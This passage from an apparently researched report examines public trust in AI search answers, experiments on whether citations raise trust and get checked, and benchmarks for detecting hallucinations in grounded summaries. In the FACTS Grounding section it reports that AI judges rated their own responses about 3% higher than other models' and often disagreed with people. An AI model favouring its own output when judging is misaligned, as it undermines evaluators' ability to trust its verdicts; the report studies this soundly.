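It is less clear that reviewers are a source of the belief that grounded tools cannot err. Albrecht-Crane quotes a newsletter that called NotebookLM "a game changer for education" and a marketing blog that called it a "mindblowing way to learn faster". The praise is extravagant, but neither quotation is a claim that the tool doesn't hallucinate. The clearest claim of that kind came from a seller, LexisNexis, which advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

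### What surveys of trust measure

Surveys reach far more people than interviews do, but they measure trust in general. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) uses a YouGov survey of people in six countries. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* covers 5,153 American adults. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives figures from the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, as does Press Gazette. That report's questions were about chatbots instead of search summaries. Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* covers a YouGov survey of 19 markets.

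| Source of the figure | Date | Whose answers | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | 5 June to 15 July 2025 | People who had seen an AI search answer in the past week | They "strongly" or "somewhat" trust such answers | 50% |
| Pew Research Center | 18 to 24 August 2025 | Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results | They have at least some trust in the information | 53% |
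| Press Gazette | 2026 report | All respondents | They trust answers from AI chatbots | 20% |
| The Decoder | 2026 report | Active chatbot users | They trust AI-generated news | 44% |
| Search Engine Journal | Presented July 2026 | Americans | They trust AI search | 28% |

The first two results are nearly identical, but the surveys offered different answer options. In the Reuters Institute survey, people could say that they neither trusted nor distrusted AI answers, and between a quarter and a third did. Pew's two groups, those with at least some trust and those with little or none, add up to 99%, so almost nobody could have given a neutral answer. Some of Pew's 53% might have chosen a middle option if they'd had one. Only 6% in Pew's survey said they trusted the summaries a lot.

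Reported trust in chatbots depends mainly on whose answers are counted. In the Reuters Institute podcast *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026), the report's co-author Amy Ross Arguedas explains that trust is low in the whole population but quite high among people who use chatbots for news. People who trust chatbots may be more likely to use them, or using them may build trust. Unlike chatbot answers, AI summaries appear in search results without people choosing to see them. In a Pew survey from 17 to 23 February 2026, 60% of American adults said they read the summaries at the top of search results (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 2026).

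Comparing percentages of different groups can make users look more careless than they are. The Decoder contrasts the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news with the "only 4 percent" who regularly click through to the original sources. But the 4% is a share of all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news. GIJN, a network of investigative journalism organizations, quotes the report's figure of 42% for chatbot users. The two click-through figures are consistent, because about 10% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 42% of 10% is roughly 4%.

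People who click the links in an AI search answer aren't always checking its accuracy. In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted the answers. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may click to read more about a subject, or that they come to trust the answers because the linked pages match them.

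When the 2025 survey asked people why they trusted AI answers, they mostly mentioned speed, convenience and the large amount of information behind them. Many added that they checked important answers elsewhere, which suggests they believe the tools can make mistakes. But these replies don't show whether people think a cited answer is safe or that a summary only repeats its source. A survey could test this by showing everyone the same AI answer, with a link for half of them, and asking how likely it is to be true. It could then ask those who saw the link how likely the answer is to match the linked page, and whether the page might contain something important that the answer left out.

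## Do citations raise trust, and do readers check them?

People tend to say they trust an AI answer more when it has citations, and most readers never open the cited pages. But several of the best-known experiments measured only what people said about their trust, not whether they acted on wrong answers. In an experiment that measured both, links to good sources made people more confident and also less likely to accept a wrong answer.

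### The effect of adding citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own in March 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no citations, one citation or five citations with every answer. For some people, the citations were relevant pages, which the software found by searching Google for the finished answer. For others, they were random pages from searches for other participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

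Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Trust with random citations was therefore only about 0.13 points higher than with none.

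According to the paper's abstract, trust increased even when the citations were random. But the 0.13 gain for random citations comes from two estimates with standard errors of about 0.09 each, so it could easily be chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, although some people rate almost everything highly. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the true standard errors would be nearly twice as large. The 0.39 gain for relevant citations would probably still be distinguishable from chance after that correction, but only narrowly.

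The lower score for random citations is also hard to explain. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it. They did this for 193 (10%) of the 1,976 answers with citations. The other 90% looked the same whether the citations were relevant or random. For the checked answers alone to produce an average gap of 0.27, those with random citations would have to score about 2.7 points lower than those with relevant ones. The checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55 on a scale that ends at 10, so a gap that large is almost impossible. People also didn't trust later answers less after checking a random citation. The two groups may have had different rating habits.

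A much larger experiment provides better evidence that references raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers that Google's AI had written for nine searches, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One randomly chosen group saw the answers with clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. The references increased trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend. When each search was analyzed separately, the effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine, including one about jobs replaced by AI.

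Li and Aral also found that references raised trust by about as much when some were broken, invalid or invented, which they describe as a "veneer of rigor". But the faulty version of each answer was mostly sound. In seven of the nine answers, they replaced only one reference. The other two already contained hallucinated references, which both groups saw. The experiment shows that one bad reference did little to reduce trust, probably because few people noticed it. It doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad.

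### People who check differ from people who don't

Ding and colleagues report that trust fell when participants checked the citations. But participants chose whether to check, and those who did may already have been suspicious, so checking itself may not have lowered their trust.

Suppose 100 people read an answer, and 20 of them doubt it from the start. Those 20 check the source and rate their trust in the answer at 5, while the other 80 don't check and rate theirs at 8. The people who checked then report trust three points lower than those who didn't, even if checking changed nobody's mind.

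The researchers' theory predicts this pattern because it treats trust as the opposite of monitoring, just as someone who trusts a mechanic doesn't watch the repair. Their analysis adjusts for factors such as sex, politics and place of residence, since men, liberals and people in cities checked more often. It can't adjust for how doubtful each answer seemed before the check, because nobody recorded that.

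A fair test would ask a randomly chosen half of the participants to open the source. Researchers would compare everyone in that half with everyone in the other, including people who ignored the request. Dropping those people would bring back self-selection, because only those who chose to comply would remain.

### Do citations make people accept wrong answers?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of pilot participants got it right. Theta was wrong half the time. The researchers also varied whether its answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

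| What participants saw | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without an explanation, links led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong.

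Adding links led participants to accept fewer of Theta's wrong answers. Yet when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links raised their rating of how well it had justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and their confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43. Researchers who collected only these ratings would have concluded that links made people more gullible.

Most people still accepted the wrong answers, though. Commercial tools usually give an explanation as well as links, and participants shown both accepted 77% of wrong answers, almost the same as the 78% for answers with neither.

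The links, which came from Perplexity, were also unusually good. The researchers found that all of them were real and relevant and tended to be accurate, so a participant who opened one could often find the right answer. But audits of deployed tools have found many citations to pages that don't contain the relevant fact, and a reader who opens such a page may learn only that the claim is unsupported. Kim and colleagues suggest that useless links could even make a wrong answer look more trustworthy, but they didn't test this.

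Some of Theta's wrong answers came with self-contradictory explanations. Theta once said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations were contradictory, and the researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so something else about those three questions might explain part of the difference.

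### How often do people open the sources?

The best evidence on ordinary behaviour comes from browsing records. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) covers a month of browsing by a representative panel of 900 Americans. They clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots, in which participants hovered over references more often than they clicked them. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

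| Source of the figure | Setting | What counted as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* | Ordinary browsing | Clicking a source cited in an AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Experiment with people's own questions | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers with citations |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | User study of chatbots | Clicking a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, lower for the others |
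| Kim and colleagues | Experiment with quiz questions | Clicking at least one link | 26% of answers with links |

People seem to check citations more when a study's task is to answer correctly. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT, and the click rate was 64%. Experiments therefore probably overestimate how often people check citations in everyday life.

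People also differ widely in how often they click links, which averages don't show. In the quiz experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one, while 45 clicked at least one whenever they could.

Hovering over a citation is a weak measure of checking, because it showed participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment only a web address. Some may also have hovered by accident. Among people who saw five citations, 58% hovered at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Five citations may invite more checking, or they may just take up more of the screen.

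People also seem to overestimate how often they click. Nearly half of those who trusted AI search answers in the Reuters Institute's survey said they always or often clicked the links. The survey counted people instead of visits, but its result is still hard to reconcile with a click rate of 1%.

A 1% click rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most everyday searches don't need verifying. Some people also check an answer without using its citations. To include those checks, *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of 199 people using a chatbot to find information, recorded every web address they visited, including web searches and other AI tools.

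Readers who open a source can still miss the error. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Participants again chose for themselves whether to check, so the actual benefit of clicking may be larger or smaller than this difference.

### How researchers check

Checking sources is part of an academic researcher's job, so researchers should be better at it than most people. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 11 doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers use AI tools for work they had already planned to do. Each participant thought aloud for 30 minutes and then answered questions. The team didn't tell them beforehand that the study was about verification, to avoid influencing them.

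The participants checked most carefully when they were looking for literature to cite. When they asked for a summary of a paper they knew, they checked parts of the paper if something clashed with what they remembered. They checked least when the paper was unfamiliar, often accepting the summary even though they were less able to spot mistakes in it on their own.

Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other work. Waiting saves effort on material they never use. But an unchecked claim can shape someone's thinking in the meantime, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that people may never get round to checking.

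Some participants noticed mistakes and let them pass. One saw that a summary had confused GPT-4 with GPT-4V, a version that can interpret images, and decided that it "kind of doesn't matter", but did check where the paper's data came from because that was the purpose of the task. Another participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, looked up one quotation in the source paper and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. This participant accepted the quotation as correct and didn't check the other three quotations.

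Participants who checked a claim usually opened the source and searched for it. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then removed the word "theory" and found the passage. Others' searches failed because the AI tool had reworded the source or because they couldn't remember its exact wording. A failed search could mean that the claim is false or that the paper words it differently.

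Checking could also introduce a mistake. One participant followed a link to Consensus, a research search tool, which wrongly labelled a paper as a systematic review. The participant, who didn't want systematic reviews, discarded the paper. Other attempts to check sources ended at dead links or the wrong page. One person asked a tool three times for better sources and got invented references, along with the same two partly relevant links.

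The study doesn't give a success rate, because the team observed how people checked and didn't grade every answer for errors. The team also couldn't count quick decisions not to check, because people rarely mention them when thinking aloud. The study is mainly useful for showing how checks fail even when skilled people make them.

### Why clicking seldom reveals an omission

A reader who doubts a particular claim knows what to look for. If an answer includes the claim that tessavan caused no serious side effects, the reader can open the news item, look for side effects and find that it doesn't mention them. The check takes less than a minute and requires no medical knowledge.

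Checking the claims in an answer does not reveal what it omits. The woman who asked about tessavan for her 72-year-old father could check every fact in the answer and find no mistake. To discover the age limit, she would have to read the news item looking for what the answer left out, or already suspect there was a limit.

She might come across the age limit by accident, since the item is only a few sentences long. That is much less likely with a 60-page report. A reader can check five claims by finding five passages, but would have to read the whole document to check for omissions, which would use up most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

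Prior knowledge can help readers spot distortions. One of the researchers observed by Visani Scozzi and colleagues noticed that a tool had merged two items in a list from a paper. But most people ask for a summary because they haven't read the source. They may need to see the evidence for what the summary says and also what it left out, as the clinicians did when they confirmed omissions from a list.

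### Do warnings and highlights help?

A tool could point out the doubtful parts of its output rather than rely on readers to look for errors. Do and Geyer (2025) tested four ways of doing this on 148 fellow employees at IBM in *Hide or Highlight*, a paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Participants read short biographies by ChatGPT in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. They then judged whether a statement about each person was correct, and could follow a link to the person's Wikipedia page.

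| How the biography appeared | Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) | Correct judgements | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True parts highlighted in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Removing the false parts or making them vague led to significantly more correct judgements than highlighting them in orange. Neither change was significantly better than leaving the biography as it was, although both increased trust in the system. The differences in how often people opened the link could be due to chance.

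Orange highlighting did worst, which is surprising because those participants could see which parts were doubtful. They may have opened the link less because they thought the colours made checking unnecessary, but the experiment can't establish that. The evidence on highlighting is mixed, because an earlier study by Do and other colleagues found that answers were easier to verify when they were colour-coded by how factual they were.

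Removal and vagueness probably did better mainly because they left fewer errors in the text, rather than because of how the text was displayed. The false statements that participants judged came from the original biographies, and these two versions had removed them or made them vague. Human annotators had identified the errors in advance. A commercial tool would need software to find them, and that software would sometimes flag true statements.

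In a source-grounded summary, such a mistake could create a new distortion. If the software wrongly flagged the age limit in the tessavan trial, removing the limit would create the kind of omission readers find hardest to notice. Making it vague might turn "excluded people over 65" into "excluded some people", which is accurate but useless to a 72-year-old. Do and Geyer marked each removal with "[..]", so readers knew something was gone. Participants rated the shortened biographies as slightly less complete than the originals, but the difference wasn't significant. They had never heard of the people described, so they had little basis for judging what was missing.

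Li and Aral also tested highlighting, using green for statements that Google could support and orange for those it couldn't support or that other pages contradicted. The colours reduced trust in the answer as a whole, even when readers saw green as well as orange. The experiment asked for only one set of ratings per answer, so it can't show whether people became more suspicious of the orange statements and relied on the green ones as before, which would be an improvement.

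A conversational warning such as "I'm not sure" might encourage people to check sources. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, six people decided whether to accept a chatbot's answers to quiz questions. They opened the source 70% of the time when an answer began with that warning, compared with 30% otherwise. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

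Those are large differences, but six people are too few to establish how big the effect is. The paper's averages also imply that when participants didn't check an answer, they accepted it nearly every time if its citations were unrelated, but only about 62% of the time if they matched. It isn't clear why they would treat the two so differently without opening the source. A warning on every answer might also lose its effect once users got used to it, which a short experiment can't detect.

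### Would more precise citations help?

When a citation opens the exact passage, readers have less need for the kind of text search that failed for the researchers. One participant in that study received the page number of a quotation, but most had to find the passage themselves. NotebookLM shows the passage when the reader hovers over a citation, which might also lead more people to see it, since chatbot users hover over citations more often than they click them.

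None of these experiments compared citations to passages with citations to whole pages, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Passage-level citations could help readers catch false claims but make them less likely to notice omissions. For example, a reader shown only the sentence about seven attacks and eight won't see the age limit in the next sentence. Displaying the surrounding paragraph would reduce this problem, but only when the missing fact is nearby.

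Another proposal is to label how the source supports each sentence. Sarkar and colleagues designed a taxonomy for this, but its effect on readers has not been measured. Labeling "tessavan reduces migraine attacks" as an "inference" could alert readers to the overgeneralization, but mislabeling it as a "paraphrase" would make it look better supported than it is. Even human annotators often disagree about how a source supports a sentence, so software would probably get many labels wrong.

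Both ideas need to be tested in an experiment that measures what readers do. Researchers could show people an answer about tessavan with a link to the page, a link to the passage or a labelled passage, then ask them whether a 72-year-old should take the drug. Some answers should contain a false claim, and others should be accurate but leave out the age limit. A display that helped only with false claims would still leave the daughter with the wrong idea about her father.

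## Which methods catch claims that were added or altered?

Software can check a summary against its source without anyone reading both. Most checkers use some version of this procedure:

1. Split the summary into atomic claims.
2. Find the source text most relevant to each claim.
3. Decide whether that text entails the claim.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

Suppose a tool summarizes the tessavan item like this:

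> In a 12-week trial, tessavan cut migraine attacks from eight a month to seven and caused no serious side effects. Martin Feld, who led the study, called it a promising first step.

| Atomic claim | Closest source text | Does the source entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| The trial lasted 12 weeks. | "In a 12-week trial" | Yes |
| Tessavan cut attacks from eight a month to seven. | Seven attacks on tessavan, "compared with eight for those taking a placebo" | No, because the source compares two groups |
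| Tessavan caused no serious side effects. | None | No |
| Feld led the study. | Feld "was not involved in the study" | No, the source contradicts it |
| Feld called tessavan a promising first step. | Feld's quotation | Yes |

The source supports two of the five claims, so the summary scores 40%. A more lenient checker might accept the second claim and give the summary 60%. Other evaluators fail the whole summary if any claim lacks support. This catches serious errors that a percentage can hide, since a summary with 19 accurate claims and one invented dose would score 95%.

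The earlier steps can also go wrong. If the search in step 2 returned only the item's first sentence, the checker would reject Feld's remark even though the summary quotes it correctly. A checker can also miss attribution drift. When a summary states as fact that tessavan is a promising first step, the checker can pass the claim because Feld's quotation contains nearly the same words.

### Earlier checkers

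The oldest automatic scores count the words and phrases that a summary shares with another text, usually a human-written summary. They need little computing power but rarely detect altered facts. A summary can use exactly the same words as the source and still reverse the result, as in "Those taking tessavan averaged eight attacks a month, compared with seven for those taking a placebo."

Question-answering checks catch that kind of swap. The software turns a claim into a question, such as how many attacks a month people on tessavan averaged, and answers it once from the summary and once from the source. Different answers suggest an error. But the method depends on asking the right questions and recognizing when differently worded answers agree.

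Entailment models compare the summary directly with the source. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) trace their development in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. SummaC, from 2022, compared single sentences of the summary with single sentences of the source, so it could struggle with a claim such as "the 12-week trial excluded people over 65" if the source gave the trial's length and age limit in separate sentences. AlignScore compared longer chunks of text. MiniCheck's developers had few real errors to train it on, so they used GPT-4 to write artificial ones.

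LLM judges need no special training, only a prompt. One prompt tested in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tells the judge to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or needing no support, such as a greeting. The judge must give a reason for each label and quote the source text that supports or contradicts the sentence. It may use outside knowledge only if that knowledge is trivial.

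### How often checkers agree with people

Tamber and colleagues ran old and new checkers on four collections of summaries that people had already checked. The table gives each checker's average balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of faulty summaries it flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Random guessing scores 50%, as does passing every summary. HHEM is a checker made by Vectara, a company that sells RAG software.

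| Checker | Claim by claim | Whole summary at once |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 65% | 58% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 67% | 66% |
| MiniCheck (small) | 69% | 63% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 59% |
| o3-mini | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 77% |

(For the last three models, the right-hand column gives the better of two prompts.)

Splitting the summary into claims helped the smaller checkers, but the strongest ones did better with the whole text. This may be because false alarms add up. If one rejected claim is enough to fail a summary, a checker that wrongly rejects 3% of sound claims will fail about 46% of flawless summaries with 20 claims. The comparison doesn't test this explanation, and the LLMs also had different prompts for the two methods.

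Even the best result, 77%, is too low for anyone to rely on a single verdict. These judges are now old, but in Google's later tests, GPT-5's verdicts still often differed from people's.

### FaithBench and the problem of borderline additions

One of the four collections is much harder than the others. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, collected summaries by ten models of passages on which five popular detectors often disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked every doubtful phrase and gave it one of three grades. The tessavan item can illustrate them:

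- Unwanted: "Tessavan caused no serious side effects." The source doesn't support the claim, and general knowledge doesn't either. "Feld led the study" is also unwanted, because the source contradicts it.
- Benign: "Migraine is more common in women than in men." The claim isn't in the source, but it is true, and a reader might welcome it.
- Questionable: "Tessavan brought a modest benefit." Some people would call this a fair description of one fewer attack a month, and others would call it an added judgement.

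A summary's overall grade is the worst grade of anything in it, and a summary with no marked phrases counts as consistent.

The annotators first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements. Before discussion, their agreement could be as low as 0, which is no better than chance. After discussion, their agreement on whether a summary was consistent or unwanted was 0.75, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.58 when questionable summaries counted as a separate group. Two specialists working alone may therefore mark quite different things in the same summary, and the final labels depend partly on their discussion.

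Counting benign additions can also change how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate of unwanted hallucinations among ten models, at 49%. When benign and questionable additions counted too, its rate rose to 84% and it tied for seventh. A doctor who wants only what a patient's record contains should prefer the stricter count, though the lenient one may be more useful to someone reading about an unfamiliar subject.

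Detectors did little better than chance on these summaries. GPT-4-Turbo did best, with a balanced accuracy of 58%, and GPT-3.5 scored below 50%. But Bao and colleagues chose the passages because detectors disagreed about them, and when two detectors disagree, one must be wrong. These were hard cases, so detectors would score higher on an ordinary mix of summaries. For the same reason, Claude's 49% is not its usual error rate.

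### FaithJudge: showing the judge what people marked

Tamber and colleagues did much better on FaithBench with FaithJudge, a method that gives an LLM judge the source article along with other models' summaries of it. Each of those summaries comes with the phrases people marked, the grades they gave and the related source text. The judge then assesses a new summary of the same article. If several models had already wrongly called Feld the leader of the study, for example, the judge could use the marked errors to check for the same mistake in the new summary.

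To test the method, the researchers hid the annotations for one summary at a time and showed the judge the other nine. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with at most 69% for the same model on FaithBench without examples. The judge also caught more hallucinations as the number of examples increased, which is good evidence that the examples caused the improvement. Adding votes from other judges didn't help.

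The 84% excludes borderline cases, which made up a fifth of the 750 summaries in the version of FaithBench that Tamber and colleagues used. Among the rest, FaithJudge missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. In a separate test that counted benign and questionable summaries as faulty, its balanced accuracy was 78%. Some of FaithJudge's apparent errors may come from mistakes in the annotators' labels, since Tamber and colleagues noticed some.

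FaithJudge is useful for comparing models on a fixed set of articles, but it can't check a summary of a newly uploaded report, because nobody has annotated other summaries of that report. It may also be weaker on new models if they make errors that none of the annotated models made.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara has ranked models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. Its detection model, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The original test used about 1,000 articles, half of them shorter than about 217 words. As models improved, the top ones got such similar results that the test no longer separated them well.

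In late 2025, Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens. They cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are complex texts, including technical manuals. The new prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer." It also limits models to information in the passage and summaries to 20% of the passage's length.

Hallucination rates rose sharply on the new test. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries and did not make the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These results date from the test's launch, so they exclude models released in 2026.

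Error rates were higher for longer articles, as Vectara expected. But limiting summaries to 20% of the article's length allows 100 words for a 500-word article and 2,000 words for a 10,000-word one. Some of the increase may come from longer summaries rather than harder articles. Reporting errors per claim would help separate the two effects.

The detector's mistakes also affect the rates. The leaderboard uses Vectara's commercial version of HHEM, which may be better than the open version in the table above. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a March 2026 benchmark listing, reports that a Vectara detector had perfect precision but only 27% recall, so everything it flagged was a real hallucination, but it missed almost three quarters of the faulty answers. If HHEM performed the same way on the leaderboard, a model that hallucinated in 20% of its summaries would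 appear to do so in about 5%. The listing doesn't establish that HHEM does, because the texts were different.

Vectara also has a commercial interest in finding frequent hallucinations. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. But Vectara's researchers helped produce FaithBench and FaithJudge, which exposed HHEM's weaknesses, and that makes their work more credible.

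### Does reasoning make summaries less faithful?

The models above 10% on Vectara's leaderboard all reason before they answer, which suggests that reasoning might cause hallucinations. Vectara's *How we fine-tuned Mockingbird V3 MM for semiconductor AI agents* links to an earlier analysis in which DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. This comparison is closer because the two models share a base, but R1 also had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

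By contrast, the three models with the lowest FaithJudge hallucination rates in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) are all reasoning models: Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.3%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%) and a later version of DeepSeek-R1 (9.8%). GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, had a rate of 15.9%. This order would be very surprising if reasoning always made summaries much less faithful.

The length of the summaries may explain part of the disagreement. In the large study of conversation summaries, reasoning models generally included more key facts than similar ordinary models. On a test that passes or fails each summary as a whole, including more facts could by itself make a model look less faithful. Reasoning models may also draw more conclusions of their own, which Vectara's prompt forbids. A good test would give one model the same documents with reasoning on and off, require summaries of equal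 length, and have people check the claims. Without such a test, the leaderboard is a reason to test a reasoning model on one's own documents, but not to avoid all reasoning models.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding covers a wider range of tasks. People wrote 1,719 requests for a model to summarize, rewrite or answer a question about a document of up to 32,000 tokens. The model must use only that document. Half of the requests are private, so developers can't train their models on them.

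LLM judges mark a response as ungrounded if it contains even one unsupported claim. They also disqualify responses that avoid the request. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, a model might reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain why revenue fell.

The first version, from January 2025, averaged the verdicts of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own responses about 3% higher than other models' responses. The judges also differed in strictness. Before disqualifications, Gemini passed 87% of GPT-4o's responses to the public requests, and GPT-4o passed 72%. In a separate test, Gemini accepted 56% of the responses that people had labeled ungrounded, and GPT-4o accepted 32%.

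*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the judging prompt. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 87.8% on the first version, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the second. Since the requests were the same, most of that drop probably came from the new judging.

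The new judges are still far from matching people. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, and their published percentages imply these counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses it caught | Grounded responses it wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

GPT-5 caught more of the bad responses, but people agreed with only 40% of its rejections. Gemini passed 83% of the grounded responses and GPT-5 passed 73%. At those rates, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%.

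Given that figure, much of the gap between the leaderboard's top scores and 100% could consist of the judges' mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in December 2025 with 74.2%, and The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.2%. The best model may therefore fail on fewer requests than the roughly one in four that its score implies.

However, the judges' error rates probably vary between models, so 78% isn't a firm ceiling. By the same calculation, a model with no grounded responses would score about 42%, because the judges miss so many ungrounded ones. But OpenAI's o3 scored 36%, so either the judges disqualified many of its responses for not addressing the request, or they were stricter with o3 than with the models in the test against human ratings.

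Google has an interest in these results too, since it runs the benchmark, supplies one of the judges and competes on it. The benchmark also uses a judge from OpenAI, which limits the effect of any bias towards Gemini, and the private requests make it harder for any company to prepare for the test.

### Why one model gets such different scores

The table shows Vectara's figures from late 2025, the results from the 2025 FaithJudge poster and the December 2025 results for FACTS Grounding, all converted to failure rates.

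| Model | Vectara | FaithJudge | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | (not given) | 31% |
| GPT-5 | Over 10% | (not given) | 30% |
| Grok 4 | Over 10% | (not given) | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | (not given) | 6.7% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | (not given) | 6.3% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | (not given) | 11.9% | 54% |

Both a model's rate and its rank can change from one benchmark to another. Gemini 3 Pro was within a point of second place among the 15 models on FACTS Grounding, but it wasn't in the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard.

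The choice of documents makes a large difference even with the same judge. With o3-mini as the judge, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 18 of 72 hard FaithBench articles (25%), but on only 1 of 139 questions from RAGTruth, another of the four collections. Output length also matters. Vectara limits it, while FACTS Grounding asks for long responses.

The tests also treat refusals differently. Vectara leaves them out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately. FaithJudge counts a response that fails to summarize the article as a hallucination, and FACTS Grounding counts one that doesn't address the request as inaccurate. Suppose a model refuses to summarize 10 of 100 documents and hallucinates in 9 of the other 90. Its hallucination rate would be 10% under Vectara's method. Under the other two, its failure rate would be 19% if all ten refusals counted as failures.

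The choice of judge can matter more than any of these. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses by o3-mini, using the same annotated examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash found hallucinations in 29 responses (6%), o3-mini itself in 64 (13%), and Llama 4 Maverick in 94 (18%). Although these counts differed threefold, all three judges agreed that Llama 4 Maverick's responses contained the most hallucinations of the three models they compared.

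## Which methods catch omissions and overstatement?

Checking each claim in a summary against the source cannot reveal omissions. Suppose a summary of the tessavan item makes seven claims, and the source entails all of them. Without the claim that the trial excluded people over 65, the summary still scores 100%, because the source entails the other six.

An overstated claim is easier to catch, at least in principle, because it goes beyond the source. The item doesn't entail "tessavan reduces migraine attacks", so a strict enough checker will reject that sentence. A lenient one may accept it, since the group taking the drug did have fewer attacks. Checkers can catch some omissions the same way. If a source reports that a drug helped adults under 65 and the summary reports that it helped adults, omitting the age limit makes the claim broader, and a checker can test the broader claim against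 the source.

To find facts that a summary omits entirely, a checker has to list the facts in the source and look for each one in the summary. Every summary leaves out much of its source, so the checker also needs a way to decide which missing facts matter.

### Judges find additions more easily than omissions

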